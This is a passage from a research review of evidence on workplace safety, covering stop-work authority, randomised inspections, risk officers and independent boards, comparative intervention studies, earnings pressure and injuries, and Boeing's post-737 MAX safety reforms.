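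Wards can be short of nurses on days when they receive unusually ill patients, and the researchers could adjust for this only as far as hospital records describe how ill each patient was. The studies support the claim that staffing affects harm, but they do not show how much of the effect comes from safer behaviour, because none of them observed what nurses did differently.

### The right to stop work

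Many companies in dangerous industries give every worker the right to halt a job that looks unsafe. At the tank, any crew member could call off the entry and the supervisor would have to accept it. Critics object that people will not use this right if they expect to be punished for it. *Stop-work authority*, an article for safety managers in Safety+Health, mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work.

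*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reviews earlier research on stopping unsafe work. In focus groups run by Weber and colleagues, workers' willingness to stop a job depended partly on job security and on how they thought others would respond. A written policy helped because workers could point to it as their reason. But companies often require staff to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, and can then hold the crew responsible for carrying on if there is an accident. Assertiveness courses have made people in aviation more willing to challenge their superiors during training, but researchers have not found that the wider programmes containing these courses improve safety.

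Havinga then spent three months observing work at a water company and went out with six of the crews that repair leaks and burst pipes. These crews often stopped work, usually by handing the job to another crew, and thought little of it. The company had plumbers who worked alone, pairs with an excavator, and a dispatch office that assigned jobs. Crews found it easy to stop when they could see stopping as the best way to get the job done, and they did not regard it as a safety decision.

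Safety procedures had less influence. A checklist might make a crew consider stopping, but a crew that could not follow a rule at a site assumed the next crew could not either, and carried on. Havinga and colleagues conclude that a company should give crews other ways to finish a job that they can arrange themselves. At the chemical plant, that might mean a number the crew can ring at night for a ventilation team.

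Defenders of formal authority reply that it should be judged by whether anyone has ever used it. If a plant that cleans dangerous tanks has gone five years without stopping a job, its policy is probably decoupled from practice. A manager can check this fairly easily, and can also find out what happened to the people who stopped a job, especially those who turned out to be wrong. Some safety researchers consider it essential to support people who stop a job by mistake, because a crew that sees a colleague mocked for a false alarm will hesitate next time.

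The test is sensible but imperfect. The water company's crews would pass it in practice, but a search for formal stop-work reports might well find none, because the crews treated their decisions to stop as ordinary rescheduling. A well-run plant also gives people fewer reasons to stop. Neither Havinga nor the focus groups measured injuries, so the evidence shows when people use their authority but not how much harm that prevents.

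### Outside inspectors

The tester, the supervisor and the crew all depend on the same company for their pay, but a government inspector does not. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in hazardous industries, which California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection, with 409 similar workplaces it had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. The plausible range for the effect on injuries was 2 to 18 per cent. There was no sign that inspected firms lost sales, cut jobs or closed more often.

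Reviewers at the US Department of Labor rated this evidence as moderate. The regulator had picked workplaces at random, but Levine and colleagues did not have the list it had picked from, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other features.

The same researchers later studied inspections assigned by a proper lottery. Each year the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates, and where a local office could not visit them all, software chose among them at random. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the trial, the study covered 13,251 workplaces and inspections reduced serious injuries (those that cause days off work) by about 4 per cent over four years. If inspections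 had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise about 7 times in 100, so the result narrowly missed the usual threshold of 5 in 100 for statistical significance.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published version, gives a larger figure of 9 per cent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. Arnold Ventures describes the 4 per cent as conservative because inspectors also visited 24 per cent of the comparison workplaces within three years, which shrinks the difference between the groups. But the researchers had committed to the analysis behind the 4 per cent in advance, which makes it harder to dismiss. The effect of one inspection is probably between the two.

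Even the lower figure, which amounts to 0.8 fewer serious injuries per visit, makes inspections look like good value. A visit cost OSHA about $3,400. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury cost society about $41,600 in 2005, so each visit saved roughly $33,000, before counting what employers spent on repairs.

Employers supplied the injury figures, and an inspection might affect their record-keeping as well as their safety. A company that feared another visit might report fewer injuries, and one fined for poor records might report more. Partly for this reason, Johnson and colleagues counted only serious injuries, which are harder to hide.

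An inspection also affects a company's other sites. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, found that serious injury rates fell by 2.2 per cent at other workplaces belonging to the same company, and by 7.7 per cent at those in the same region, but detected no effect on neighbouring companies. OSHA could treat a fault found at one site as a repeat violation at another, which gave head offices a reason to act. Inspectors also discussed the strengths and weaknesses of each employer's safety system with its managers, so some of the benefit may have come from advice, which is a form of persuasion, though these advisers could also issue fines.

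### Safety specialists and independent directors

Within a company, the closest equivalent to an inspector is a specialist who reports to someone outside the production line, like the tester with the key to the hatch. One objection is that a separate safety department lets everyone else stop caring about safety. The supervisor may decide that hazards are now the tester's responsibility and pay less attention to those the tester does not check.

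American banks provide evidence for this. Many appointed chief risk officers around 2000, when regulators were trying to limit risk-taking. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that these banks then bought more new and complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. Pernell told the University of Toronto that banks had expected the appointments to reduce risky behaviour, or at least to keep executives out of jail.

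The researchers offer two explanations. Other managers may have become less careful once somebody else was responsible for risk, as the objection predicts. But the risk officers also wanted to increase profits themselves. According to the American Sociological Association, they cut the financial cushions that banks kept against losses, on the grounds that these did not serve shareholders. A tester who earned a bonus for finishing tanks early would not be a safeguard either. The second explanation therefore counts against specialists who share the production line's goals, but not against independent ones. Banks already planning to buy derivatives may also have been keener to appoint a risk officer.

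A study of workplace injuries is more favourable to specialists. A 2009 ruling by Delaware's Supreme Court made executives who are not directors more legally accountable. Shen, Yerramilli and Zou (2021) found that injury rates then fell at workplaces of companies incorporated in Delaware, relative to similar workplaces of companies incorporated elsewhere. The fall was larger where risk executives who were not directors had more power. Risk executives therefore seem useful when they have both power and personal liability, though the ruling covered other executives too.

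Independent directors, who are supposed to have no other ties to the company, can check the executives. In the early 2000s, US reforms required most listed companies to give these directors more than half of their board seats. *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a conference paper, reports that injuries rose at companies that had to change their boards, and that these companies became less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. If these findings are right, outside directors might be pressing for short-term profit at workers' expense.

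Guo and Wang found the opposite on both points. Their *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) compares companies that had to change their boards in 2003 with companies that already complied, using data from 1996 to 2008. In the first group, injury and illness rates fell by 9 per cent of the average relative to the second, and the chance of a safety violation fell by 17 per cent. These companies also spent more on safety and were more likely to include it in the chief executive's pay.

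The conference abstract gives no sample or effect size, while Guo and Wang describe both their method and how the change came about, so their result deserves more weight. But according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*, the companies that had to change started with nearly 4.4 more injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers than the others. Companies with unusually high rates tend to improve anyway, which could account for part of the fall in injuries. It is plausible but unsettled that independent boards prevent injuries, and the claim that they cause more is poorly supported.

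Guo and Wang found the improvement mainly at companies where long-term, employee-friendly investors held an above-average share. Shareholders elect the directors, so a board that is independent of management may do little for workers unless they want it to.

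## Which lever does most, and whether any works alone

Some good evidence supports each of the four views, but researchers have rarely tested the levers against each other. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) makes the broadest comparison. It covers research up to July 2015 and analyses 100 studies of 120 interventions, from lectures to new machinery. It separates interventions aimed at individual workers (their attitudes, skills or fitness) from those aimed at the group or organisation (its climate, rules, incentives or equipment).

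Most of their results are odds ratios, which are the odds of injury with the intervention divided by the odds without it. The odds of injury are the number of workers hurt divided by the number not hurt. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and one below 1 means fewer injuries. The last column of the table applies each ratio to a workplace where 10 of every 100 workers would otherwise be hurt in a year.

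| Intervention | Odds ratio | Plausible range | Workers hurt per 100, instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical training | 1.04 | 0.75–1.44 | 10.4 |
| Inspections and enforcement, after one to three years | 0.95 | 0.93–0.97 | 9.5 |
| Teaching and education | 0.90 | 0.56–1.46 | 9.1 |
| Group discussion and counselling | 0.67 | 0.38–1.21 | 6.9 |
| Programmes aimed at both individuals and the organisation | 0.62 | 0.40–0.96 | 6.4 |
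| Engineering controls | 0.28 | 0.10–0.75 | 3.0 |

These results cover the first year, except for the enforcement figure. Measures aimed at the organisation generally did better than those aimed at individuals, and engineering controls, which change equipment or surroundings, did best. Enforcement had a small effect, but it was consistent across most of the studies. Dyreborg and colleagues point out that a small effect can still prevent many injuries when a law or an inspectorate reaches a whole industry.

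Training did little on its own. A programme of classes and coaching for 4,000 US postal workers, meant to prevent back injuries, had an odds ratio of 1.11, indistinguishable from no effect. This is compatible with the sizeable gains in knowledge and compliance that other meta-analyses attribute to training, because those gains lead to smaller reductions in injuries. Dyreborg and colleagues do not conclude that companies should stop training. Workers need to know how to use equipment such as gas meters, but training cannot make up for faulty equipment.

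Work on leadership and climate produced modest and uneven results. Zohar's 2002 trial of supervisor feedback had an odds ratio of 0.25 for minor injuries, one of the lowest in the review, but none of the other three leadership studies measured injuries. In one of those three, construction foremen received feedback on their safety conversations for 26 weeks, but only one aspect of climate improved, and only in one of the two groups. The review does not include Zohar and Polachek's later trial, which would have strengthened the case for leadership.

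### How far to trust the ranking

Dyreborg and colleagues rated about a third of the studies as high quality, a quarter as moderate and over 40 per cent as low. Most of the pooled figures in the table come from studies that did not assign workplaces at random. The few randomised trials had less favourable results. The only trial of enforcement had an odds ratio of 0.99, the only trial of a programme aimed at both levels had 0.88, and the only trial of engineering controls over the first year had 0.72. None of these could be distinguished from no effect. The ranking of the levers may well be right, but the effect sizes in the table are probably too large.

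Dyreborg and colleagues found no studies that tried to change safety culture. They also report no results on hiring or staffing levels, so we cannot use their review to rank these against other levers.

They found only two studies of economic incentives. One followed Finnish farmers who could get cheaper insurance by making fewer injury claims. Claims for injuries that caused up to 29 days off work fell by 8 to 20 per cent, depending on severity, but claims for more serious injuries did not fall. That pattern suggests some under-reporting, but the researchers doubted that under-reporting explained the whole fall, because it should have reduced claims for the least serious injuries most, and it did not.

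### Why engineering controls come out ahead

Safety specialists use the hierarchy of controls to rank protective measures by how little they depend on people behaving well. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by replacing it with something less dangerous, then engineering controls, then rules and training, and finally protective equipment. At the chemical plant, the best option would be to clean the tank from outside with a remote hose so that nobody goes in. Permanent ventilation would come next, then the air test and entry permit, and last a breathing mask.

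Safer hospital needles prevented more injuries when workers could no longer choose the old ones. In two studies, hospitals replaced conventional needles with safer ones and removed the old stock, and needlestick injuries fell by 80 per cent in one and 51 per cent in the other. A Texas hospital introduced safer devices but left the old ones available, so a nurse in a hurry could still use the familiar needle, and injuries fell by only 22 per cent.

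Two studies of loggers in West Virginia give the sharpest contrast. One programme gave company representatives eight hours of safety training, visited sites and offered companies cheaper insurance, and its odds ratio was 1.00. The odds ratio was 0.27 when other companies replaced some chainsaw work with tree-cutting machines operated from a cab. The difference is hard to dismiss, although companies that could afford the machines may have differed in other ways, and the training result was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit.

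The 0.28 figure for engineering controls still needs some caution because it is pooled from only two studies. In one, hospitals introduced a safer container for used needles, and injuries involving containers fell by 82 per cent. Injuries from all sharp objects fell by only 15 per cent, because most did not involve containers. An engineering control can nearly eliminate the hazard it targets and leave the others unchanged, whereas an inspection or a better supervisor may slightly reduce many hazards. A company that knows its main danger should usually redesign the equipment. The choice is less clear for a company that has many small dangers or does not know what its dangers are.

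Some rules also work very well when companies enforce them. At one Norwegian workplace, managers made eye protection compulsory for metalworkers, gave two warnings and then dismissed anyone who still refused. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and the improvement lasted ten years. The study covered a single workplace and had no comparison group, but a fall of 93 per cent is too large to be an ordinary fluctuation. Compliance was easy to check because a supervisor can see from across the room whether someone is wearing goggles.

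### Why a ranking of correlations is different

He and colleagues ranked 38 possible influences on safety climate. Interactions between people at work came first, the organisation's general climate (for example, whether groups communicate well) second, and leadership third. Equipment and inspections are not near the top of this list, but that is not evidence against them, because the two rankings measure different things.

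He and colleagues ranked factors by how strongly they were linked to safety climate, which is itself only moderately related to injuries. Most of the studies they used measured the factor and the climate at the same time, so it is hard to tell which came first.

A correlation also doesn't measure how easily a manager can change the factor. Suppose trust between colleagues correlates .60 with climate and workload correlates −.20, and that both correlations are entirely causal. A team-building course that raises trust by a tenth of a standard deviation would improve climate by 0.06 standard deviations. Hiring enough people to cut workload by a full standard deviation would improve it by 0.20, over three times as much, although workload has a much weaker correlation with climate.

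A ranking of correlations cannot include a measure that every site has adopted. If every plant in a survey had ventilated tanks, ventilation could not correlate with anything, even if it saved many lives. He et al. suggest that the factors they ranked could help to improve climate. The ranking is a sensible way to choose what to test next, but they did not test whether changing any of the factors works.

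### Four measures in one company

*Road safety improvement in large companies* (1996) describes a trial at the Swedish telephone company Televerket that compared several levers, using five groups of about 900 drivers. Four groups each received one measure, the fifth received none, and the researchers compared accidents per distance driven over the next two years. The reductions in the table come from Gregersen (1999), in *Company car drivers*, and the details of each measure come from Dyreborg and colleagues.

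| Measure | What the drivers received | Fall in accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group discussions | Three one-hour meetings of 8 to 15 drivers, led by a colleague, on road safety problems and what to do about them | 55.8% |
| Driver training | Nearly eight hours of manoeuvring, skid control and driving while describing the traffic aloud | 39.7% |
| Bonus | A fund for each working unit, which shrank with every accident a driver caused; the unit spent the rest on a shared treat | 23.5% |
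| Campaign | Meetings, films and pamphlets about seasonal dangers | Not significant |

The bonus result is the least certain of the three reductions. *Road safety improvement in large companies* lists only discussions and training as reducing accident risk compared with the group that received nothing. Dyreborg and colleagues found a significant reduction for the bonus, with an odds ratio of 0.72, but they warn that employees may have pressed each other not to report accidents as well as to avoid them.

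The campaign and the discussions both tried to change attitudes, but the campaign failed and the discussions did better than every other measure in the trial. In the campaign, trained colleagues told drivers what was dangerous, whereas in the discussions the drivers worked out the problems themselves and the company had agreed to follow up their suggestions. Dyreborg and colleagues suspect that this commitment from management contributed to the result. If so, the discussions combined persuasion with a change in what managers did.

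Training also reduced accidents at Televerket, contrary to the general pattern. The course taught one specific skill that the drivers used every day, whereas many of the weaker programmes in the review tried to prevent all kinds of injury with general instruction. The company matched the groups rather than randomising them, so some of the differences between measures may come from differences between the drivers. No group received two measures at once, although Gregersen suggested combining the training with the discussions.

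### Programmes that combine levers

Since each lever seems to depend on the others, many safety programmes use several. The review by Dyreborg and colleagues gives some support to this approach. Combinations aimed only at individuals did little. For example, a programme on 316 farms in Iowa that combined safety reviews, health screening, education and payments for taking part had an odds ratio of 0.99. Programmes that also changed the organisation usually did better, especially when they included an engineering control.

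That pattern makes it hard to tell whether combining levers helps. According to the review, every controlled study of a programme aimed at both individuals and the organisation included at least one engineering control. Training and new equipment may strengthen each other, or the equipment may account for most of the effect. In a rare example without new equipment, managers of a bridge and tunnel project combined safety campaigns, feedback and a prize for the safest site. Injuries fell by 25 per cent, which was barely statistically significant, and only a tenth of the workers said they had changed their habits. The prize may also have discouraged workers from reporting injuries.

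Bronkhorst and colleagues tested a programme combining values and leadership in five Dutch healthcare organisations, including a hospital and a home care provider. Over six months, senior managers met staff to discuss safety, supervisors took three half-day courses in leadership, and teams debated statements about safety online and then in person. The programme covered 46 teams, and another 45 carried on as usual. Four of the five organisations assigned teams at random.

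Safety climate rose from 3.41 to 3.46 on a five-point scale in teams with the programme and fell from 3.36 to 3.28 in the others, a difference in change of about 0.2 standard deviations. Participation improved by slightly more, and compliance did not improve detectably. Staff saw more concern for safety from senior managers and colleagues but no significant change in their supervisors, who had taken the leadership course. Safety knowledge and motivation did not change either.

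These are small gains for six months of work, and they come entirely from questionnaires; the researchers did not count injuries. Only 520 of the 1,323 employees completed both surveys. Staff who reported that the programme had changed actual procedures rated their own safety behaviour more highly, as critics of purely verbal programmes would expect, but enthusiastic employees might rate everything more highly. Bronkhorst and colleagues could not tell which of the three activities had helped, and they recommended that future trials give different groups different combinations.

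### A letter to twelve thousand firms

Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance*, ran a much larger randomised trial with Chile's biggest occupational safety organisation. Its experts had just visited 12,761 firms with up to 50 workers and sent each manager a long, hard-to-understand safety plan. The researchers then sent some managers a letter about the importance of teamwork for safety, with 20 pamphlets to hand out to workers. The pamphlets stated that the manager had received a safety plan, listed the firm's main risks and explained how to reduce them.

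Accidents per worker fell by 15 per cent in firms that received a letter, compared with firms that did not, and the effect was still present 15 months later. Accidents also became about 10 per cent less severe, so workers had probably not just stopped reporting minor injuries. More workers took safety courses, but Brahm and colleagues calculate that the extra training explains only part of the improvement.

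The result is consistent with the finding that information alone does little, because the pamphlets did more than inform people about hazards. Once workers knew that the manager had a plan, they could ask why nobody was following it, and the manager knew they could ask. An outside expert had also visited every firm in the trial before the letter was sent, so the trial shows what a cheap message can add to such a visit, not what it could achieve by itself.

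Brahm and colleagues also sent managers one of three emails, assigned at random and independently of the letter. One compared the firm's accident record with its industry, another linked to a two-page summary of the safety plan, and the third estimated what accidents cost the firm. The letter reduced accidents mainly where the manager had also been emailed firm-specific information. This is one of the few direct signs that two measures work better together, but it is tentative because the researchers had too few firms to examine the emails separately and pooled them.

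The letter worked best in firms that had already adopted some safety practices but not all. It also worked better where each supervisor had few workers, staff turnover was low and the firm had few competitors. Brahm and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory. They suggest that cooperation is worthwhile only when people expect to keep working together, and that a message cannot replace the supervisors or basic equipment a firm lacks.

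### The Michigan programme and its English repetition

The best-known combined programme began in 2004 in the American state of Michigan, where 103 intensive care units in 67 hospitals tried to reduce infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes the programme's checklist of five practices that prevent infection: washing hands, disinfecting the skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile coverings, preferring a vein under the collarbone, and removing lines that patients no longer need. Each unit also kept a trolley with everything needed to insert a line.

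The rest of the programme was about people. Each unit formed a safety team that included a senior hospital executive. Staff joined weekly conference calls for six weeks and met colleagues from across the state at workshops every six months. The programme asked infection specialists from outside the units to report the infection rates, and units could see how they compared with others. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of line use to 1.4.

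The programme had no comparison group, so the fall could have had other causes. Later evidence suggests the programme caused much of it. In a randomised trial elsewhere, units that used the programme improved more than units that did not. Spain ran a similar programme in 192 units from 2009, and according to *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections*, the risk of infection halved within 18 months.

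England repeated the programme as Matching Michigan in more than 200 units between 2009 and 2011. The final rate in adult units was 1.48, almost the same as Michigan's. But the units joined in four waves, and those still waiting to join were improving as fast as those already taking part. Infections that patients acquired outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were falling just as quickly. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* puts the overall fall at 60 per cent, but notes that units varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections.

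Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English intensive care units, 17 of which took part in the Matching Michigan programme. One unit transformed its practice because of the programme, five used it to reinforce what they were already doing, and 11 changed little. Many staff thought they had already solved the problem because the government had been promoting the same infection-control practices since 2007, and in one unit somebody changed the programme's title on a file to "Exceeding Michigan".

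England had also copied the checklist more faithfully than the arrangements around it. Units attended two training events and then did not meet again, few people joined the online sessions, and each unit collected its own infection data. Only two of the 17 units consistently used the checklist while inserting a line. Eleven had difficulty involving an executive, and only three displayed their infection rates to staff. Some units with high rates blamed the data, and some with low rates, which were not always accurate, concluded they had nothing to change.

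The unit that transformed itself had discovered that its infection rate was much higher than anyone had thought. A senior doctor then let nurses watch him insert lines and interrupt him if he made a mistake, to show junior doctors that the rules applied to everyone. In another unit, a junior doctor described inserting lines with only a pair of gloves because the senior doctor on duty insisted on it. Both units had access to the same training and checklist, but they differed in what senior doctors did and whether a nurse could stop them.

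These observations favour the views that emphasise leadership and authority, but the infection rates support them less clearly. Many English units achieved low rates without the programme's methods for changing culture, after years of national targets, inspections and compulsory reporting. Dixon-Woods and colleagues conclude that the five practices were probably the main influence on infections and that hospitals can get staff to follow them in several ways. The combination used in Michigan was one effective way, and others worked in England, including government pressure that many staff disliked.

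### The trial that would settle it

A factorial trial could separate the levers' effects by testing every combination. With values training, changed rewards and supervisor feedback, there are eight combinations, from none of the three to all of them. If researchers randomly assigned 20 of 160 plants to each combination, 80 plants would receive training and 80 would not, and comparing the two groups would give an estimate of training's effect. The researchers could estimate the effects of rewards and feedback in the same way without recruiting more plants.

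The same trial would show whether the levers depend on each other. If training works only when supervisors support it, plants with training alone should not improve, unlike plants with both. If only rewards matter, training and feedback should add little in any group. Detecting such dependence takes about four times as many plants as detecting an average effect of the same size, because it requires comparing two effects, each estimated from only half the plants.

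None of these studies is such a trial. Televerket tried its measures one at a time, and the Dutch organisations used all of theirs at once. The Chilean researchers tested two measures separately and together, but both were messages about safety. A trial that counted injuries would need thousands of workplaces, since even Brahm and colleagues had too few firms. An insurer or a regulator could recruit that many. With fewer workplaces, researchers could instead use audits by inspectors who do not know which plants received which measures, as Zohar and Polachek did with only 26 teams.

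## Whether safer conduct survives pressure to deliver

Few researchers who ran trials of safety programmes have checked whether the gains lasted when orders piled up or profits fell. The better audit scores in Zohar and Polachek's trial would be harder to maintain in a month when head office wanted faster work.

Production pressure is pressure to deliver output, profit or a release on time, and it competes with safety for effort and money. People who put values or leadership first expect commitment to safety to hold under this pressure, provided it is genuine. They think that if a supervisor has for years delayed late jobs to do the air test, the crew will expect the same when the pressure is greatest. People who put incentives first answer that pressure is itself an incentive, usually stronger than any safety bonus, so they expect commitment to give way once safety threatens delivery. A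 manager who must reach a profit target by Friday is in much the same position as the employee in the multitask model, who earns a bonus for output and nothing for care.

### Companies that only just meet their forecasts

Pressure is hard to measure because managers who cut corners to reach a target have no reason to admit it. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, identified it indirectly. Financial analysts forecast a listed company's earnings per share each quarter, and investors often punish companies that fall short. When eBay missed analysts' forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, its shares fell 22 per cent, according to Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

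Suppose analysts expect a company to earn 50 cents a share. If it is heading for 49 cents, it can reach 50 by postponing maintenance or running its lines faster. A company heading for 70 cents has no need to do this, and one heading for 30 cannot save enough. Companies that report 50 to 52 cents are therefore unusually likely to have squeezed their costs or staff, and Caskey and Ozel treated them as the companies under most pressure. Some companies reach 51 cents by luck, however, and some that finish on 49 squeezed just as hard and failed. Both errors make the companies classed as under pressure look more like the others, so the comparison probably understates the effect of pressure.

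The researchers linked these results to injury records from 2002 to 2011 for individual workplaces of 868 US companies. Injury rates were about 12 per cent higher at companies that met or just beat their forecast than at the others. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, an article from Caskey's business school, gives the rates as about one worker in 24 injured in a year, compared with one in 27.

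Heavier workloads and spending cuts were both linked to more injuries at the companies under pressure. But an extra 10 per cent of output per employee was linked to only about 1 per cent more injuries, so workload can explain only a small part of the gap. Cuts in discretionary spending may explain more, but that category, like the overheads that Haga and colleagues used, covers much besides safety.

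In three settings, pressure had less effect on injuries. Among companies that just met their forecasts, workplaces with more union presence had injury rates 6.4 per cent lower, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog that quotes the study. Rates were 4.8 per cent lower in states where employers pay high premiums for workers' compensation insurance. Companies that did more business with the government also had fewer injuries, probably because agencies can turn away bidders with poor safety records. Insurance and government contracts make injuries expensive for the company, and unions can object as soon as a manager orders a faster line. These results support incentives and outside checks. However, Caskey and Ozel did not measure values, so their study cannot show whether companies with more committed managers resisted the pressure better.

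Some evidence suggests that senior leaders can make safety worse in a bad quarter. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2020 study by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, who found that workplaces within easy travelling distance of headquarters normally had fewer violations, but that the pattern reversed where managers were under pressure to meet earnings forecasts. A plausible reason is that executives who visit a plant when profits are short ask about output. Site visits could therefore help or harm safety depending on the company's finances, which weakens the case for recommending them as a safety measure.

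Pressure can also harm people outside the company. By the same account, Thomas, Yao and colleagues found that US companies released 15 per cent more toxic substances when they were close to missing their forecasts than when the result was not in doubt.

### Do financial analysts make it worse?

In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018) found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, although pressure from forecasts might be expected to have the opposite effect. They used injury records from the same regulator and years as Caskey and Ozel. A company at the 75th percentile for the number of analysts following it had 1.27 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers than one at the 25th percentile, a difference equal to 16.4 per cent of the average rate. The result held after they allowed for whether a company had just met its forecast.

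Analysts might prefer to follow well-run companies, so Bradley and colleagues also looked at companies that lost analysts because brokerage firms closed or merged, which was unrelated to the companies' own safety. Injury rates at their workplaces then rose by about a third relative to similar workplaces. The increase supports the idea that analysts act as monitors, but it is suspiciously large. A company usually loses only an analyst or two in a single closure or merger, and that seems unlikely to matter more than the whole difference between heavy and light coverage.

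Bradley and colleagues suggest that analysts notice neglect of safety because accidents eventually cost shareholders money. Companies with more analysts were more likely to include safety in executives' pay, and their managers discussed safety more often on calls with investors. The effect was stronger where unions were weak and where analysts lived nearby. By contrast, Abdulsalam studied brokerage mergers in *Do Financial Analysts Influence Employee Treatment?* and found that companies treated employees better after losing analysts. Treatment of employees is a broader measure than injuries, so both results could be correct, but the disagreement is a reason to treat the monitoring explanation as tentative.

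Caskey and Ozel's finding is compatible with that of Bradley and colleagues, because a company that twenty analysts follow may be better run in general and still be one cent short of forecasts in a particular quarter. Studies of stock market listing also have mixed results. Injuries fell after private equity firms bought listed companies, which removed the quarterly forecasts, although the new owners also wanted a clean record before selling. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at the listed companies, probably because journalists had been watching them more closely. Attention from investors, analysts and reporters seems to improve safety when they can see how safe a company is, but to damage it when they can see only the profit figure.

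### Do safer companies last longer?

In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020) studied more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and found that safer organisations had lower odds of survival and shorter lives. Most of the team had expected them to survive longer. The result is evidence against what defenders of values programmes often argue, that a company can resist short-term pressure and come out ahead in the long run because good staff stay and accidents are costly.

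Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds* reports that organisations with insurance claims for serious injuries, such as those that kept someone off work for at least three days, survived up to 56 per cent longer than those without such claims. The advantage was greatest for large, old companies. For companies with more than 100 employees, it disappeared only when claims passed about $9 million a quarter. Companies with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims, and high claims were more likely to shorten the survival of young or fast-growing companies.

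The data could not show why companies with more injuries were more likely to survive. Busy companies have both more injuries and better prospects than companies that are winding down. Pagell and colleagues adjusted for growth, staff turnover and output per worker, but they sometimes had to use stand-ins for these, so some of the bias may remain. They also measured injuries, not safety spending, so the study does not show that paying for ventilation shortens a company's life. Better evidence comes from Levine and colleagues' California study, in which inspections reduced injuries with no sign of extra closures. Most companies can therefore probably afford a moderate improvement in safety, though they may not be able to afford to prevent every serious injury.

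Even a small survival advantage for careless companies would make them a larger share of an industry over time. Suppose a region has 50 careful plants and 50 careless ones, and that each year 6 per cent of the careful plants close but only 4 per cent of the careless ones do. A careless plant then lasts 25 years on average and a careful one about 17, a gap close to the largest that Pagell and colleagues found. After 25 years, about 11 careful plants and 18 careless ones are still open. The careless share has grown from 50 to about 63 per cent, although no manager has become less careful. A values programme at one plant cannot prevent this, but a cost that falls on every plant can, and managers can more easily keep safety promises when competitors face the same cost. AI developers, some of which have weakened their pledges to pause development, face a similar problem.

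### Boeing before the door plug

Boeing, the American aircraft maker, has used values programmes, incentives, staffing and leadership changes to improve safety since two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators blamed a new software system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, took over Boeing's job of certifying each finished 737 MAX as safe to fly.

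The company responded with an ambitious values programme. It opened a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up in 2019 and began urging staff to "Seek, Speak & Listen" in 2020. From 2021 it required all employees to train every year in its safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks. Its policy stated that "we make safety our top priority". The board set up a permanent safety committee, and executives could lose bonuses if they broke safety rules.

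Under a law that Congress passed after the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA appointed experts to judge how well Boeing's safety programme was working. They read over 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Many employees did not know about the safety programme or its purpose, and people at all levels doubted that it would last. Boeing counted how many people had completed the training but did not test what they had learned. In August 2023 it replaced "we make safety our top priority" in its policy with "safety is our foundation", which is vaguer because it does not say what should happen when safety and output conflict.

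Rewards had changed very little. Product safety made up a third of an operational score that itself counted for 15 per cent of the company's performance score, and it accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the 2022 annual bonus. Executives' long-term awards also required them to complete safety training, which rewards attendance. Because the bonus is only part of an executive's pay, the safety measure did little to offset whatever the rest rewarded.

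Boeing had done more about authority. Over 1,000 of its employees approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and in 2021 the company separated their management from the design engineers. The panel judged that this reduced interference but still left room for retaliation, for example when managers set salaries or ranked people for furlough. Some of these employees had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Managers could also be asked to investigate safety reports about their own departments. Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their manager, but Boeing had no reliable system for recording what managers heard. Experienced staff were also leaving. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, so the panel is more likely to have heard too little criticism than too much.

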